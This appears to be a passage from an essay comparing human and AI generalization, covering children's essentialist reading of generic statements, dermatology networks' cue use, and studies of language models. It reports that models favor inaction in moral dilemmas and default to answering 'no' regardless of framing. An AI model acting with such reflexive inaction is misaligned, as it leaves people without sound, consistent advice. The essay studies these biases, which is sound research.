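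Children draw similar inferences about people, with less justification. Gelman and Heyman (1999), in *Carrot-Eaters and Creature-Believers*, told 115 five- and seven-year-olds about imaginary characters such as Rose, who eats a lot of carrots. Half heard a noun for each character ("She is a carrot-eater"), and the other half heard a verb phrase ("She eats carrots whenever she can"). Both groups knew the same thing about Rose's diet, but the children who heard the noun thought her habit was more stable over time and in different circumstances.

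Generic statements, such as "Girls wear pink", can have a larger effect, because they describe a whole group. In 2012, Marjorie Rhodes, Sarah-Jane Leslie and Christina Tworek tested this with an invented group called Zarpies, who varied in race, age and sex so that they shared no visible feature. Four-year-olds and adults who heard generic statements about Zarpies came to see them as a fundamentally distinct kind of person. In another experiment, the researchers led some parents to think of Zarpies this way, and those parents used more generic statements when they discussed Zarpies with their children, so the belief can encourage the language that spreads it.

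*How generic language shapes the development of social thought* (Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie, 2025) reviews later versions of the experiment. In a typical one, each page of a 16-page picture book shows one Zarpie with a new trait. Some children hear "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs", while others hear "This Zarpie is scared of ladybugs". The children who hear generic statements are more likely to think that a trait is inborn, that many Zarpies share it and that a Zarpie could not lack it. The effect lasts at least several days.

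Even generic statements that point to an outside cause can have this effect. In one experiment, some children heard that Zarpies have striped hair because someone teaches them to paint it, and others heard the same explanation about a single Zarpie. The children who heard the generic version later saw Zarpies' traits as more innate and inflexible. Similarly, parents who made more generic statements about gender had children with stronger essentialist beliefs about it, even when the statements contradicted stereotypes, as in "Girls play football". This finding is a correlation, and parents and children may share beliefs for other reasons, but it agrees with the experiments.

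Noyes and Keil (2020), in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, found a more flexible pattern in a preregistered study of 240 American children. They described an invented group using generic statements about either biological or cultural traits. Children of all ages concluded that the traits were not accidental, but four- and five-year-olds attributed them to upbringing, while six- to nine-year-olds thought they were inborn or learned depending on the type of trait. Rhodes and colleagues reply that essentialism has several components, so testing one cannot settle the matter.

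The two sides agree that generic language makes a trait seem typical of a group for a reason, but disagree about whether children think the reason is inborn. Either belief may lead children to misjudge individuals. A child who expects every Zarpie to fear ladybugs will misjudge one that doesn't, whether the child thinks the fear is inborn or comes from upbringing.

### False beliefs and unfair ones

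Some beliefs of this kind are false, and a model that learned them would make the same mistake people do. For example, Gelman cites a survey in which most Americans agreed that two people of the same race are always more genetically similar than two people of different races.

Other generalizations are accurate about the group. Suppose 70 percent of Zarpies are scared of ladybugs, compared with 30 percent of other people. "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs" is then reasonable to say, but a gardening club that turned away all Zarpies would wrongly exclude the three in ten who are not scared. This would be unfair even if the 70 percent figure were exactly right, because the club would be judging each applicant by other people's fears.

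Generic statements make this worse because they tolerate exceptions. One brave Zarpie disproves "All Zarpies are scared of ladybugs" but not "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs", just as male birds do not disprove "Birds lay eggs". A person can therefore meet many exceptions without giving up the belief. Gelman also describes an experiment in which generic statements about an invented group of "non-citizens" led children to require less evidence before labeling someone a member. The children also tended to ignore consequences such as jail or deportation.

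People disagree about which groups to treat this way. According to Gelman, essentialist beliefs about race became stronger with age among children in the United States and weaker among children in Israel. There is therefore no single human standard for a model to match here, and many people would reject their own first impressions if they thought them over. In such cases, it is better for a model to generalize in ways people would endorse than to imitate how they generalize.

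Researchers also disagree about why shared names have their effect. Vladimir Sloutsky and colleagues argue that young children treat a shared name as another similarity between two objects, like a shared color, rather than as a sign of a hidden kind. They taught children two categories that differed in the ratio of buttons to fingers, then asked for inferences without mentioning the names. The children mostly went by overall similarity. Gelman objects that the ratio rule was strange and demanding, and cites experiments with clearer categories in which children did use category membership. If Sloutsky is right about some cases, a language model could reproduce the effect without any belief about hidden natures, because sharing a noun makes two descriptions more alike.

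Language models readily produce broad generalizations. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models often made broader claims than the originals, for instance by turning a result about a study's participants into a generic statement. In a direct comparison with summaries written by people, the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalization.

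A model that writes generic statements may not draw conclusions from them. To test this, researchers could give a model the picture book in either generic or specific wording, with a newly invented name in place of "Zarpie". They could then ask whether a member of the group who grew up elsewhere would still have the trait. A model that answered differently depending on the wording would be treating the wording as evidence about the group, as children do.

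### Moral decisions

*Omission bias* is a tendency to prefer harm caused by inaction to equal or smaller harm caused by action. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder tested for this bias by giving 22 dilemmas to several language models and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. When dilemmas set the overall benefit of an action against a moral rule, the models favored inaction more strongly than people did.

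A second, preregistered study with 474 people found the same preference for inaction. It also found that most of the models tended to answer "no", a bias that people did not have, so the models' advice could reverse when the question was worded the opposite way. For example, such a model might answer "no" both when asked whether to continue a treatment and when asked whether to stop it. Both biases appeared again in a third study, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

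The preference for inaction may not be an error. Many people, including many philosophers, think doing harm is worse than allowing it, and on their view some preference for inaction is correct. Answering "no" to both versions of a question is harder to defend, because the two answers contradict each other whatever moral theory is right.

A model that matched the participants exactly would have had a weaker omission bias and given steadier advice, but it would also have been less altruistic. The models' biases also did not seem to come directly from human writing. Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared models with and without the additional training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training was the likely source. Several generations of models have come out since, so the size of the biases may have changed. Still, the study gives reason not to assume that a model's bias is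 copied from humans just because the two look alike.

### Can context override the default?

A defender of human-like generalization can reply that the shape bias is only a default. Children extend names by shape for solid objects and by material for substances, so a model that learned from them would also learn to change its rule. On this view, a model that relied on shape in a skin clinic would have copied people badly.

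The reply depends on context reliably overriding the default in people, which is doubtful for social groups. Rhodes and colleagues report that adults can understand a generic statement as describing outside causes when those causes are explicit and prominent, but that this is often not their first interpretation. Experience may have more effect than context. Gelman cites a study of Israeli and Arab children in which those at integrated schools became less essentialist about ethnicity as they grew older, although they were more aware of it. A model that copied both people's default and their ability to override it would override it no more reliably than people do.

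Medicine is a better case for the reply, because experts do learn to look differently. They learn to override their usual way of looking from many cases with known diagnoses, not just from knowing that they are looking at skin. Lucieri and colleagues point out that pattern analysis, a common method of judging lesions, takes years of training to use successfully, and that much of the skill seems to lie in unconsciously recognizing whole patterns.

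A model also needs access to the right information. To test whether their networks had it, Lucieri and colleagues took networks trained on ordinary skin pictures, froze most of the weights, and retrained only the final layer on pictures with some cues removed. In both collections, the networks could then classify lesions by color alone nearly as well as networks trained for that purpose. They could also use shape or texture alone in the large collection, but not in the small one. Before the retraining, the same networks had done poorly on such pictures, so they often had the information, but their original final layer depended on having the cues together.

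So a developer can sometimes change which cue a network uses without retraining it from scratch. This gives the reply some support, but these networks had already learned from skin lesions, and a network that had learned to ignore color and texture might have less information about them to recover. Instructing a model to use a particular cue may not be enough either. When Gavrikov and Uselis's team told a vision-language model to choose the blue object in a picture, it did so less often than it would have by guessing.

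The number of examples matters as well. Suppose a learner starts out 100 times as confident that the name of a disease goes by shape as that it goes by color, and that each confirmed case is twice as probable under the color rule. After *n* cases, the odds in favor of shape are

100 / 2ⁿ

After three cases, the learner still favors shape by 12.5 to 1. After seven, it slightly favors color, and after ten it favors color by about 10 to 1. A real network won't follow this formula exactly, but the example shows why a poor default does little harm when a disease is common and may do a lot when it is rare.

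The reply therefore works for common conditions with many reliable diagnoses, where the evidence would override almost any reasonable default. For rare conditions, the default still decides many cases, and a child's preference for shape is a poor default. A dermatologist's knowledge of which signs matter would be better. Developers would also have to report accuracy for each condition separately, since a network can diagnose most patients correctly and still miss most cases of a rare disease.
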